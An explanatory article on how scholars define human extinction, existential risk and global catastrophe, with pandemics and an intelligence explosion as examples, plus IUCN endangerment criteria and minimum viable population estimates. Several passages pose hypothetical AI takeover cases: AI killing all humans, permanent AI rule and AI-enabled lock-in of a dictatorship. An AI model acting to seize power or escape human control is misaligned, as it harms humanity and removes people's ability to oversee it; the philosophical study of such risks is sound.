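# Existential threats to humanity: pandemics and an intelligence explosion as extinction risks

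## Extinction, existential risk and global catastrophe

Human extinction is the death of the last human being, with no descendants left. A disaster could be by far the worst event in history without causing extinction. About 8 billion people are alive today, so a disaster that killed 99% of them would leave about 80 million survivors, slightly fewer people than now live in Germany.

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He wrote that most people believe the greater difference is between peace and the 99% war, but he thought it was between the two wars. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the last 1% of deaths might also prevent nearly all of the history still to come. Nick Bostrom quoted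 this thought experiment in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) to explain why extinction deserves separate treatment. Even people who disagree with Parfit about what that lost future is worth can accept that humanity might recover from a war that left survivors but could not recover from extinction.

Severe endangerment is a fall in population that stops short of extinction but is so large that humanity might not survive, although it could still recover. How few survivors would put humanity in this position is a question for population biology.

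Scholars have treated these outcomes as a distinct subject only since the early 2000s. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) grouped publications on the subject by their shared references and found ten clusters, including one on pandemics and one on artificial intelligence (AI). Its two search terms, "global catastrophic risk" and "existential risk", both overlap with extinction, and writers sometimes use them as if they were interchangeable.

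### How many deaths make a global catastrophe

"Global catastrophic risk", the looser of the two terms, came into general use through Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which defined it as a risk of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. An influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion would qualify, even if some region of the world escaped unharmed, but an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or does $10 billion of damage would not. Bostrom and Cirkovic deliberately left the definition vague between those cases, but readers soon treated the pandemic figures as a minimum. Seth Baum (2009), for example, gave the definition in a review of the book as roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages, or more.

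By that standard, global catastrophes have occurred regularly throughout history. Bostrom and Cirkovic's partial list includes the Taiping Rebellion in nineteenth-century China, the two world wars and the famine of the Great Leap Forward. Several entries are outbreaks of disease: the Black Death in Europe, the influenza pandemic of 1918, and the smallpox and other infections that devastated the native peoples of the Americas after Europeans arrived.

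Later authors proposed definitions that cover only rarer events. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster risk office, traces the main proposals. In 2016 the Global Challenges Foundation, a non-profit organisation, set the threshold at the death of at least 10% of the world's population. In 2022 Luke Kemp and colleagues raised it to 25%, and also required severe disruption of critical global systems such as food supply within years or decades. They chose the higher figure to identify events without historical precedent, and kept 10% for a lesser category that they named "global decimation". Sundaram and Mani call the 10% figure arbitrary, which seems fair, but it is still used as a shorthand.

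Whether an event counts as a global catastrophe depends on the threshold. With 8 billion people alive, 10% is 800 million deaths, eighty times Bostrom and Cirkovic's older threshold of 10 million, and 25% is 2 billion. The Covid-19 pandemic killed about 7 million people by the lower count that Sundaram and Mani give and perhaps 20 million by the highest, so it passes the 10 million threshold on some counts but falls far short of 10% on all of them. The 1918 influenza killed at most 100 million people, or 5.4% of those then living, which is ten times the older threshold but only a little over half of the 10% one. A forecast of the chance of "global catastrophe" therefore means little without the forecaster's definition.

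Some authors define global catastrophes without using death counts. Baum and Itsuki Handoh suggested in 2014 that a global catastrophe is an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. For biological dangers, Monica Schoch-Spana and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a catastrophe is a sudden, extraordinary disaster that governments and the private sector together could not contain. Both definitions come closer than a death count to explaining why such events are dangerous, but they are much harder to apply because one cannot tell from mortality figures alone whether an event qualifies.

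### Existential risk

Bostrom (2002) introduced the stricter term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks*, defining it as a risk where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". By 2013 he had reworded the definition to refer to a threat of premature extinction or of "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development".

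Two of the changes matter. "Premature" limits the first half of the definition to extinction before technological maturity, which Bostrom defines as a stage at which productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible levels. "Desirable" makes explicit that the second half depends on a value judgement, since a civilisation could keep developing in a direction nobody has reason to want.

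In both versions he wrote "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than "humanity" or *Homo sapiens* because people might evolve, or alter themselves with technology, until biologists would class them as another species. He saw no reason to call that a catastrophe in itself. The definition of extinction above mentions descendants for the same reason.

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as a risk that threatens such destruction. The loss need not be total. Ord leaves the threshold vague but expects the greater part of the potential to be gone, with very little remaining. He sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of bad future that becomes permanent: extinction, a world without humans; unrecoverable collapse, a world without civilisation; or unrecoverable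 dystopia, in which civilisation continues in a terrible form with little or no value.

All three wordings require the loss to be permanent. Civilisational collapse, the worldwide failure of government and of food, water and power systems, would be an existential catastrophe if the survivors and their descendants never rebuilt. If they rebuilt after five centuries, it would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, however dreadful those centuries were. Philosophers still disagree about how to define the loss, and Greaves surveys the options in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

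A risk is also different from the event it is a risk of, though the two are easily confused in practice. Convergence Analysis gives an example from a model of pandemics by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that each pandemic of a certain kind had a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Simon Beard and colleagues pointed out that this could mean either that one such pandemic in ten thousand causes extinction, or that one in ten thousand carries some risk of extinction. The second reading is implausible, because any global pandemic carries at least a tiny risk, but the reader has to work that out.

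### Where the categories overlap

Extinction is one of four classes of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's 2013 paper. In the other three, humanity stagnates permanently, reaches technological maturity in a hopelessly flawed form, or reaches it with good prospects and then ruins them. Bostrom counts every premature extinction as existential, including those that some theory of value might judge fairly benign.

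Some existential catastrophes would kill nobody. One of Ord's examples is an irrevocable decision to give up all further technological progress, which would destroy most of humanity's potential if that potential greatly exceeds what humanity has achieved so far. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, who suffers nothing at the time but may be harmed for life. In another of his examples, people deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable than they realised, such as machines that cannot feel. A catastrophe of this sort might be slow, and the people living through it might never recognise it as one.

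Most global catastrophes have not been existential. Bostrom plotted world population over the last century and found that the two world wars, the Holocaust and the 1918 influenza are barely visible on the curve.

Bostrom and Cirkovic, like many others, describe existential risks as the most severe subset of global catastrophic risks. This holds if a catastrophe means serious damage to well-being, but not if it is defined only by deaths, because a threshold of 10% deaths would exclude a permanent dystopia in which everyone survives. Sundaram and Mani also present existential risks as a subset, but then adopt a working definition in which global catastrophic risks are less severe than existential ones. This is not quite consistent, since it would make the two categories separate.

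### Scope and intensity

Bostrom shows these relations in a grid that places each danger by its scope (how many people it affects) and its intensity (how badly it affects each of them). He omits a third dimension, probability, from the grid.

The 2002 version has six cells. Scope is personal, local or global. Intensity is either "endurable", where people can recover from the harm or find ways to cope, or "terminal", where it kills them or cripples them irreversibly. Existential risk is the global and terminal cell. In 2013 Bostrom renamed intensity "severity", replaced "terminal" with "crushing" and added two rows for harm to later generations. (He also added a column for harms too small to notice, such as the loss of one hair.) His examples in the two columns that matter here are these:

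| Scope | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | A short-lived global tyranny |
| Trans-generational (numerous generations) | A dark age | Ageing |
| Pan-generational (all or almost all future generations) | Destruction of cultural heritage | Existential risk |

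Global catastrophic risks occupy both columns of the global row and of every row below it. Sundaram and Mani describe Bostrom's inclusion of ageing in the table as perhaps controversial, and connect it with transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits.

With the extra rows, Bostrom could separate how badly a disaster hurts people from how long its effects last. In 2002 he had classed a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade as globally endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. In the later grid, a brief global tyranny counts as crushing for the people who live under it, but not as existential, because it ends. Similarly, the disaster that kills 99% of humanity belongs in the global row of the right-hand column if the survivors rebuild within a lifetime or two, but in the bottom row if they never do.

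### Natural and human-made risks

Researchers also sort these dangers by origin. Asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and gamma-ray bursts are natural risks, while nuclear war is a human-made (or anthropogenic) risk.

Bostrom draws this distinction because humans have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so one of them is unlikely to end the species in the next hundred. That reasoning does not apply to a technology that has existed for only a decade or does not exist yet. In 2002 he listed ways in which intelligent life might end suddenly, roughly in order of how probable he thought they were. He ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, a genetically engineered biological agent fifth and naturally occurring disease ninth, though he offered the order mainly as a basis for discussion.

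Bostrom counts the first test of an atomic bomb as the first human-made existential risk. Some people feared at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom uses "risk" in a subjective sense that depends on what people could reasonably rule out with the knowledge they had. An empty cave is unsafe in this sense for anyone who cannot tell whether a lion is inside.

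Bostrom and Cirkovic concede that the boundary between natural and human-made risks is often fairly arbitrary, and take earthquakes as their example. Plate tectonics causes the shaking, but people decide where to build cities and how strongly to build them, and an earthquake would do little damage to a population that lived in tents. Infectious disease blurs the boundary in the same way. A virus may pass to humans without anyone's help, but people created the air travel, food trade and dense cities that spread it around the world.

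### Pandemics, intelligence explosions and the singularity

A pandemic is an outbreak of infectious disease that spreads across countries or continents and infects many people. The word refers to how widely a disease spreads, not how deadly it is. An engineered pandemic starts from a pathogen that people have made or modified, whether they release it by accident or on purpose.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, making progress far faster than when humans drive it. Discussions of the idea usually take the end point to be superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

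The technological singularity is a broader and looser notion than an intelligence explosion. It is a point after which machine intelligence drives change too fast for people to predict or steer. An intelligence explosion is one way a singularity might happen, but it would not produce one if the feedback loop levelled off early or people kept it under control.

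## Where definitions of existential catastrophe disagree

A pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe under any of the usual definitions. The definitions differ on disasters that leave survivors and those in which something else replaces humans. Greaves sets out the choices behind these differences: whether to count only extinction, whether to judge an event in hindsight or in advance, whether to measure lost value or lost potential, and whose probabilities to use.

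### Extinction alone, or something wider

Greaves finds the simplest definition of an existential catastrophe, the extinction of the human species, too crude. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the definition needs the word "premature". Like Bostrom, she does not count a change of species as a catastrophe in itself. She argues that humans are special because of their intelligence and high capacity for well-being, and that successors with both could carry on what matters, whether or not they live on Earth. She arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Bostrom's definition does not include the word "sentient", meaning able to feel, which makes a large difference if the successors are machines.

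A definition that counts only extinction leaves out outcomes that worry researchers about as much. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, describe a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and everyone dies. Under an extinction-only definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, even though the regime had done most of the damage long before.

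Greaves therefore uses extinction as a benchmark, so that any event about as bad as premature extinction also counts as an existential catastrophe. This works only if premature extinction is enormously bad, which she notes philosophers dispute. That claim follows fairly directly from the "total" view, which measures a world by adding up the well-being of everyone who ever lives. It is less clear on "person-affecting" views, which ask how an event affects particular people, since people who never exist cannot miss anything. Some philosophers think an early end to humanity would be an improvement because of what humans do to other animals. They might still want a word for permanent global tyranny, but they would need a different benchmark.

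### Hindsight or foresight

One way to classify an event is by its actual effects. Under this approach, nobody could be sure in the first year of a global dictatorship whether it was an existential catastrophe, because the regime might fall after a decade. Greaves does not think this rules out the approach, since people could still estimate the chance that the regime would last and act on that estimate.

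Greaves is more troubled by trivial causes. Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road. The delay slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later this leads to a permanent dictatorship. A definition that judges events in hindsight would count helping the stranger as an existential catastrophe, which seems strange. The definition could count only harm within the event itself, but then extinction would hardly qualify either, because most of the loss is in the future that never happens. It could instead count only consequences that were reasonably predictable, but Greaves points out that this is close to judging events in advance.

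### Expected value, with numbers

Cotton-Barratt and Ord do judge in advance, defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. By "value" they mean whatever people care about and want in the world.

Suppose, on an invented scale, that early extinction is worth 0 and a flourishing future is worth 100. If humanity has an 80% chance of flourishing and a 20% chance of early extinction, the expected value of its future is 80. Then a totalitarian regime takes over. Life under the regime is also worth 0, but there is a 10% chance that people will overthrow it and go on to flourish. The takeover has therefore reduced the expected value from 80 to 10, a loss of seven-eighths.

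Suppose the 10% chance of escape is realized, and people overthrow the regime after 300 years. Bostrom's definition requires a permanent loss of potential, and this loss was not permanent, so it seems that no existential catastrophe took place. On Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, one took place on the day of the takeover. The escape was then an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value, in this case from 10 to 100. If the last chance of escape disappears instead, the expected value falls from 10 to 0, and the same regime has involved two existential catastrophes. Counting it twice is a little awkward, but people living under the regime could already call it an existential catastrophe, whereas on Bostrom's definition they would first have to learn whether the loss was permanent.

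Greaves makes the test more exact by comparing the loss with what immediate, painless extinction would cost:

E(now) − E(if C happens) > α × [E(now) − E(if X happens)]

Here E is expected value, C is the event in question, X is immediate extinction and α is the "large fraction". In the example, the left-hand side is 80 − 10 = 70. Greaves suggests that α might be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. The takeover qualifies as an existential catastrophe if α is 50%, which makes the right-hand side 40, but falls just short if α is 90%, which makes it 72. She does not regard this dependence on α as a defect, because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

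The expected-value approach has the odd consequence that an event can count as an existential catastrophe even if it leaves humanity's long-term future intact. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment and leave no descendants. After 2200 everything returns to normal. With enough victims, the loss of expected value is as large as the loss from extinction. Greaves excludes this case by requiring the loss to be permanent.

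The philosopher Torres (2015) objects in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that "permanent" is too strong a requirement, since it excludes a collapse that cripples civilisation for a billion years and then ends. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition avoids this problem, because a collapse that long could use up most of the time humanity has. But without a permanence condition, the sadist's crime also counts as an existential catastrophe. Including it is not obviously worse than excluding the billion-year collapse.

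### What "potential" means

Bostrom and Ord both define existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord define it in terms of lost expected value. Greaves considers three possible meanings of "potential".

If humanity's potential is the value of the best future that is still possible, then the regime's takeover in the example above destroys none of it, because escape remains possible and the best future is still worth 100. Greaves makes the same point with a dictatorship that has a 1% chance of falling. She adds that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible, since even after extinction a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle put every atom back in place.

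Potential could also mean the expected value of the future if humanity acts as well as it can. This definition excludes too much, because people do not act well in many of the feared outcomes, such as a permanent dictatorship. The remaining option is to treat potential as expected value, which makes definitions based on lost potential equivalent to those based on lost expected value. Greaves thinks it is less confusing to say "expected value" directly.

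### Which probabilities

An expected value depends on which probabilities are used to calculate it. If they were one person's degrees of belief at each moment, a bad day that made that person more pessimistic about the future might count as an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which reflect how strongly the available evidence supports each outcome.

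However, evidence can arrive long after the event. In a case Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", a dictatorship uses advanced AI to make its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this, and everyone else remains hopeful. When the public later finds proof, expected value collapses relative to the public's evidence, but the catastrophe was surely the takeover, not the discovery.

Greaves deals with this by asking what an event would cause rather than what it would reveal. She replaces conditioning (updating the probabilities after learning that the event has happened) with counterfactual imaging (working out what would probably follow if the event happened). Finding the proof would not make the regime any more permanent, so the discovery does not count as a catastrophe.

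Another option is to define an existential catastrophe as a large fall in expected value over time, calculated using everyday objective chances. President Kennedy used chances of this kind when he put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. This definition also gives the right answer about the secret dictatorship, but someone has to decide which level of description, from chemistry to political science, to take the chances from. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities for that reason, but says that others could reasonably choose differently.

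### Four test cases

The table applies three definitions to four imagined events. The middle column uses Bostrom's 2013 wording and the last column uses Cotton-Barratt and Ord's.

| Event | Human extinction? | Lost potential? | Lost expected value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 99% of people die, and civilisation returns after 5,000 years | No | No, because the loss was temporary | Only if recovery looked unlikely at the time |
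| AI kills all humans, and its own civilisation flourishes | Yes, unless the machines count as descendants | Only if the machines' future is not desirable | Only if the machines' future has little value |
| Humans live on under permanent AI rule | No | Only if AI rule destroys most of humanity's potential | Only if life under AI rule is much worse than the expected alternative |

In the second case, the interruption lasted 5,000 years, a tiny part of the billion or so for which the Earth may stay habitable. In hindsight, little of humanity's future was lost, although nearly everyone then alive died. But to the survivors in the first winter, it might have looked like the end of civilisation, and under an expected-value definition, whether it was an existential catastrophe depends on their prospects at that point.

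Whether the fourth case counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what the AI does with its power. If the AI kept people in misery, the case would be much like Greaves's permanent dictatorship. If the AI governed well and people flourished, the case might not meet any of the three definitions, even though humans could never again overrule the AI. Anyone who thinks self-government is a large part of humanity's potential would reject that conclusion.

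Pandemics and AI differ in the first and third cases. A pathogen that killed every human would leave no civilisation behind, though another intelligent species might eventually evolve. An intelligence explosion could kill everyone but leave behind systems far more capable than people, in which case "Earth-originating intelligent life" would survive the extinction of *Homo sapiens*.

### Extinction by replacement

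Some AIs that killed humanity would not be successors worth having. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) quotes Bostrom's 2002 example of a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. A kind of intelligence survives, but there may be nobody left whose life goes well. Greaves's word "sentient" is meant to exclude machines that cannot feel. But she allows in a footnote that a takeover by unfeeling AI need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI went on to create many other beings with good lives.

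The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, applied his point about species to machines. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, "humanity" means whoever carries on what is valuable about human life, not the biological species. People could therefore merge with intelligent machines, or replace themselves with them, without necessarily causing an existential catastrophe. It might be one if the new beings had a far lower quality of life.

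The species can also survive without most of what people value about humanity. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper on the meaning of the word, takes an example from Johann Frick, who imagines generations of humans that each start from scratch, with no knowledge that earlier ones existed. Humans never die out in this example, but much of what "humanity" means is gone.

The institute's examples are changes that people undergo or choose, whereas Torres considers replacement by force. In Torres's scenario, scientists upload a religious extremist's mind to a computer, where it runs much faster than a brain, copies itself and builds a society of superintelligent minds that all share its beliefs. They violently kill every human being, then colonise space and live happily. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and prospered, so by Bostrom's 2002 definition no existential catastrophe has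 occurred. Torres calls this the "Problem of Bad Extinction".

Torres argues from the 2002 wording. The later wording includes the word "desirable", so one can reply that a future built by murderous fanatics is not desirable, however rich it is. Bostrom does treat the destruction of humanity by AI as an existential risk, as Torres acknowledges. But under the later wording, whether the killing counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how one judges the killers' civilisation. Someone who thought that civilisation wonderful enough would have to say that the death of 8 billion people was not an existential catastrophe. It would still be monstrous mass murder, but an expected-value definition measures how much of the future's value is lost, not how wrong an act is.

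Torres also describes a "Problem of Good Extinction", in which a definition based on *Homo sapiens* alone would count humanity's slow evolution into a wiser and more altruistic species as a disaster. Torres notes that Bostrom's wording avoids this problem.

To solve both problems, Torres tentatively proposes defining an existential risk as one that threatens "either our current population or any future population that we care about". This would include the extremists' massacre and exclude the improved species. The definition still depends on a value judgement, because people care about different populations. Some transhumanists, for example, might care a great deal about the superintelligent minds.

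A further objection, from Torres, is that Bostrom's grid of scope and severity mixes space and time on one scale. "Personal", "local" and "global" describe how many people are affected at one time, while "transgenerational" describes how long the effects last. An inherited mutation, for example, might affect one person now and thousands of descendants later. Torres would give space and time separate scales. This would make the grid tidier, but extinction would still be classified as global and permanent.

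### Whose idea of a desirable future?

Torres complains more generally that no fact determines what "potential" means. A transhumanist might associate it with growing productivity and the arrival of posthumans, beings whose abilities far exceed those of present people, while an anarcho-primitivist might think humanity will reach its potential only by returning to hunting and gathering.

Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the moral theory that one should maximise total well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now). In their view, Bostrom's phrase "desirable future development" reflects these values, because his classification treats any failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe.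 It would put a world in which people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone next year. They suspect that most people would find this absurd.

In the 2002 classification that Beard and Torres reproduce, Bostrom defined a "crunch" as an outcome in which human life continues but humanity can never become posthuman. Two of the other three classes, "shrieks" and "whimpers", describe posthuman civilisations that turn out badly. The Future of Humanity Institute also wrote that a permanent failure to develop advanced technology would itself be an existential catastrophe.

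Cremer and Kemp also cite evidence that these values are unusual. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They concede that unpopularity does not make a view false, but they think a small group with unusual values should not decide which risks everyone else ought to take.

The obvious reply is to leave "value" and "potential" open, as Ord and Cotton-Barratt do. A critic of technology can then put a different vision of the good future into the same definition. Cremer and Kemp accept that this is more neutral in theory, but raise several objections:

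- Ord still gives a good deal of space to settling the stars, and counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares most about freedom or equality might not.
- Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and only then decide, in a "Long Reflection", what its potential is. But people cannot tell which risks threaten their potential until they have some idea what it is.
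- Making humanity safe already involves choosing between values. A transhumanist may see slower technological progress as a danger, while someone else sees faster progress as the danger.
- A definition that looks neutral can hide its author's values, whereas Bostrom's were at least in plain sight.
- Nobody has said how severe the destruction must be, or how likely to be permanent, so two analysts could not reliably reach the same result.

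Some of these objections are easier to answer than others. People can recognise some terrible futures without a complete theory of the good life, and Cremer and Kemp themselves grant that almost nobody would want to live through a nuclear winter. Greaves accepts that the threshold is vague and asks only that authors state which definition they use. She also points out that people discuss existential catastrophes because such events would be so bad, so a definition would naturally involve values. The objection about choosing between values is harder to answer, particularly for AI, where the choice to slow down or press ahead may depend on how much someone wants the future AI might bring.

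### Speaking only of extinction

Cremer and Kemp propose that some researchers study how likely extinction and other global catastrophes are, while others study how bad extinction would be and which kinds of society are desirable. They complain that journalists repeatedly report Ord's estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe as if it were a chance of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, whose definition they criticise, similarly advise saying "extinction risk" wherever that will do, because everyone understands it.

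People with very different values can agree that extinction would be bad. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, whom Cremer and Kemp cite, thinks it would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, rather than because it would prevent future people from being born. But defining existential catastrophe as extinction alone leaves out permanent tyranny and collapse without recovery, which then need their own names. Greaves considers the definition too narrow for this reason.

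"Extinction risk" is clear enough for a pandemic but less so for AI, because speakers may or may not count machine successors as descendants. Torres wrote in Salon (2023) that most people take "human extinction" to mean that *Homo sapiens* disappears entirely and forever, while people in transhumanist and related movements often mean something else. Torres distinguishes at least six types of human extinction. A forecaster who gives a probability of extinction from AI should say whether it includes a future in which every human has died and machines are doing well.

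## How far a population can fall and still recover

The most widely used rules for judging how close a species is to extinction come from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the Red List of threatened species. By 2025 biologists had applied these rules to 172,620 species and classed 48,646 as threatened (Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues, *Three decades of classifying threatened species*, 2026).

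### Critically endangered and extinct

Under the IUCN rules, a species is extinct when there is no reasonable doubt that its last member has died. It is critically endangered when it meets any of five criteria for an extremely high risk of extinction in the wild. Baker, Hewitt and colleagues (2002) reprint the criteria in full in a report for the international convention on migratory animals. The table gives a simplified version, and its last column applies each criterion to humans, whose generations last about 30 years.

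| Criterion | A species is critically endangered if | What that would mean for humans |
|---|---|---|
| A: falling numbers | It loses 90% of its mature individuals within ten years or three generations, whichever is longer (80% if the cause may be continuing, irreversible or unknown) | 800 million people left (or 1.6 billion) |
| B: small range | Its range is under 100 km², or it occupies under 10 km², and it shows further signs of trouble such as continuing decline | Everyone lives in an area smaller than Paris |
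| C: small and declining | It has fewer than 250 mature individuals and their number is still falling | Fewer than 250 adults |
| D: very small | It has fewer than 50 mature individuals | Fewer than 50 adults |
| E: forecast | Its chance of extinction within ten years or three generations is at least 50% | At least an even chance of extinction within about 90 years |

Criterion A fits humans badly. A 90% fall would leave 800 million people, about as many as lived in the middle of the eighteenth century, when nobody would have called humanity endangered. Criterion D goes to the other extreme. Its threshold is lower by a factor of 16 million, so a stable population with 60 adults would be too large to meet it.

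A steep fall is worrying even in a species that is still numerous, because whatever has killed most of it may well go on to kill the rest. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century and none in the wild by about 1900. Akçakaya and colleagues describe a retrospective test in which the IUCN criteria would have classed the pigeon as threatened long before it disappeared. But 800 million survivors of a war that had ended would be in a very different position from 800 million people in the second year of a worsening famine. Criterion A reflects this difference only by raising its threshold from 80% to 90% when the cause has clearly stopped. The IUCN concedes that its thresholds have no formal justification beyond wide consultation and may overstate or understate the risk to a particular species.

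The concept of a "location" in the IUCN rules does apply well to humans. A location is an area in which a single event could rapidly affect every member of the species present, so its size depends on the threat. Humanity occupies many thousands of locations if the threat is a flood, but only one if it is an asteroid that darkens the sky everywhere.

Criterion E is closest to how researchers discuss existential risk. Under its lowest threshold, a species is "vulnerable" if its chance of extinction within 100 years is at least 10%, so humans could in principle qualify before a catastrophe had killed anyone. However, the IUCN asks for a quantitative analysis based on known threats and the species' known biology, so a forecaster's opinion about a future technology would be unlikely to qualify.

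### Counting down from 8 billion

Each extra nine in a death rate divides the number of survivors by ten:

| Share of people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million |
| 99% | 80 million |
| 99.9% | 8 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 |
| 99.999% | 80,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 |
| 99.99999% | 800 |

Recovery also depends on where the survivors are. If a disaster killed 99.99% of people evenly everywhere, a city of 10 million would have about 1,000 survivors and a town of 100,000 would have about ten. Nine in ten villages of 1,000 people would have nobody left. If the disaster instead spared one island of 800,000 people and killed everyone else, the death rate would be the same, but the survivors would still have their neighbours, farms and government.

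### What finishes off a small population

A small population can die out in conditions that would suit a large one, partly through bad luck. If the next generation of an isolated band consists of five children, there is a 1 in 16 chance that they are all the same sex, in which case the band will end with them unless it finds outsiders. With 20 children, the chance falls to about 1 in 520,000. The anthropologist John Moore simulated closed bands with a program called ETHNOPOP. Larger bands lasted longer, but every band eventually died out because its ages and sexes became unbalanced, according to *World ships* (2020), a review of designs for spacecraft that would carry people for many generations.

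Inbreeding takes longer to do harm. A person's inbreeding coefficient is the probability that both copies of a gene they carry descend from a single copy in a shared ancestor. It is 25% for the child of a brother and sister and 6.25% for the child of first cousins. Marin and Beluffi (2018), in *Computing the minimal crew*, take harmful effects to begin at about 5%. In a closed group of N breeding adults who pair at random, the average coefficient after t generations is roughly

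F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2N))^t

With 50 breeding adults, inbreeding (F) passes the first-cousin level after seven generations, or about two centuries. With 500, F is still below 1% after seven generations. This agrees with the evidence from other species. Akçakaya and colleagues report that genetic diversity is related to extinction risk mainly in very small populations, at about the sizes that criterion D covers.

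Biologists use the term "Allee effect" for a disadvantage that grows as a population shrinks. The usual example is that animals at low density have trouble finding mates. People also depend on one another's skills, so a group with only one midwife or one person who can repair a pump may lose that skill if that person dies.

Local disasters can trigger all of these problems at once. A flood or disease outbreak that would kill a tiny fraction of a widespread species might kill most of a population in one valley. *World ships* describes a simulation of several separate settlements, each starting with 1,000 people and with room for just under 6,000. In one of them, a random catastrophe killed so many people of breeding age that the survivors had increasing difficulty finding partners, and the settlement collapsed. Biologists call this an "extinction vortex" because each loss makes the next one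 more likely.

### The smallest viable population

Green, Gilbert and colleagues (2020) define a minimum viable population as the size at which a small, stable population has an acceptably low chance of dying out over a stated period. Researchers have to choose the acceptable risk and the period. *Minimum viable population size and population growth rate of freshwater fishes*, for example, required a 99% chance of lasting 100 years and the retention of more than 90% of genetic diversity. The estimate is unstable even after those choices are made. *Biological and Sociopolitical Sources of Uncertainty in Population Viability Analysis* warns that small changes in a model's structure or inputs can change it greatly.

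The ecologist Mark Schwartz objects to setting any minimum population size in a review printed with *On the brink between extinction and persistence*. He argues that a published minimum encourages managers to let a population fall to that number, where mistakes are especially dangerous. Anyone deciding how many people to put in a refuge could make the same error.

Most estimates for humans come from people planning voyages to other stars, but two come from work on global catastrophes. The economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, assumes that humanity needs 100 people living close together. Luisa Rodriguez, in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, uses a range of 100 to 1,000.

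| Estimate | People needed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | 80–150 | A voyage of about 200 years, after which the crew returns to Earth and finds new partners |
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | An unrelated crew, controlled births and one major disaster in 6,300 years |
| Hanson | 100 | Survivors in close contact, in a healthy environment |
| Rodriguez | 100–1,000 | A reasonable balance of the sexes |
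| Cameron Smith, simulation | About 2,000 | Only ages and sexes matter, and the group has to last some centuries |
| Cameron Smith, recommendation | 14,000–44,000, and never below 10,000 | The population has to arrive large and genetically healthy, even after a catastrophe |

(Moore's figure varies between accounts. *HERITAGE* (2017), an earlier paper on the program that Marin and Beluffi used, gives it as 150 to 180.)

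The 98 people in Marin and Beluffi's estimate are a selected crew of unrelated women and men, in equal numbers and aged about 20. The program counts the crew every year. It allows women an average of three children each while the ship is less than 90% full, and no new pregnancies above that level. It includes one large disaster, which affects 30% of the crew in year 2500, but leaves out mutation and natural selection. Marin and Beluffi also tried a crew of 25 couples with a complete ban on inbreeding, and about half of those voyages ended in extinction.

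The rules about births mattered more than crew size. When the program fixed the average at two children per woman, a crew of 14,000 died out after about 1,300 years, because two children each leaves no margin for infertility and early death. A crew of 150 survived the whole voyage when the permitted number of births rose and fell with the population and women had enough years to have children. A population of survivors on Earth could grow much faster than a ship's crew, with a planet to expand into. But nobody would have selected the survivors, and some would be injured, related or too old to have children.

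Smith, an anthropologist, wanted the population not just to survive but to still number about 10,000 at the end of the voyage, a size he considered typical of human breeding populations. *World ships*, which he co-wrote, now describes the upper part of his range as too high and Moore's figure as probably too low.

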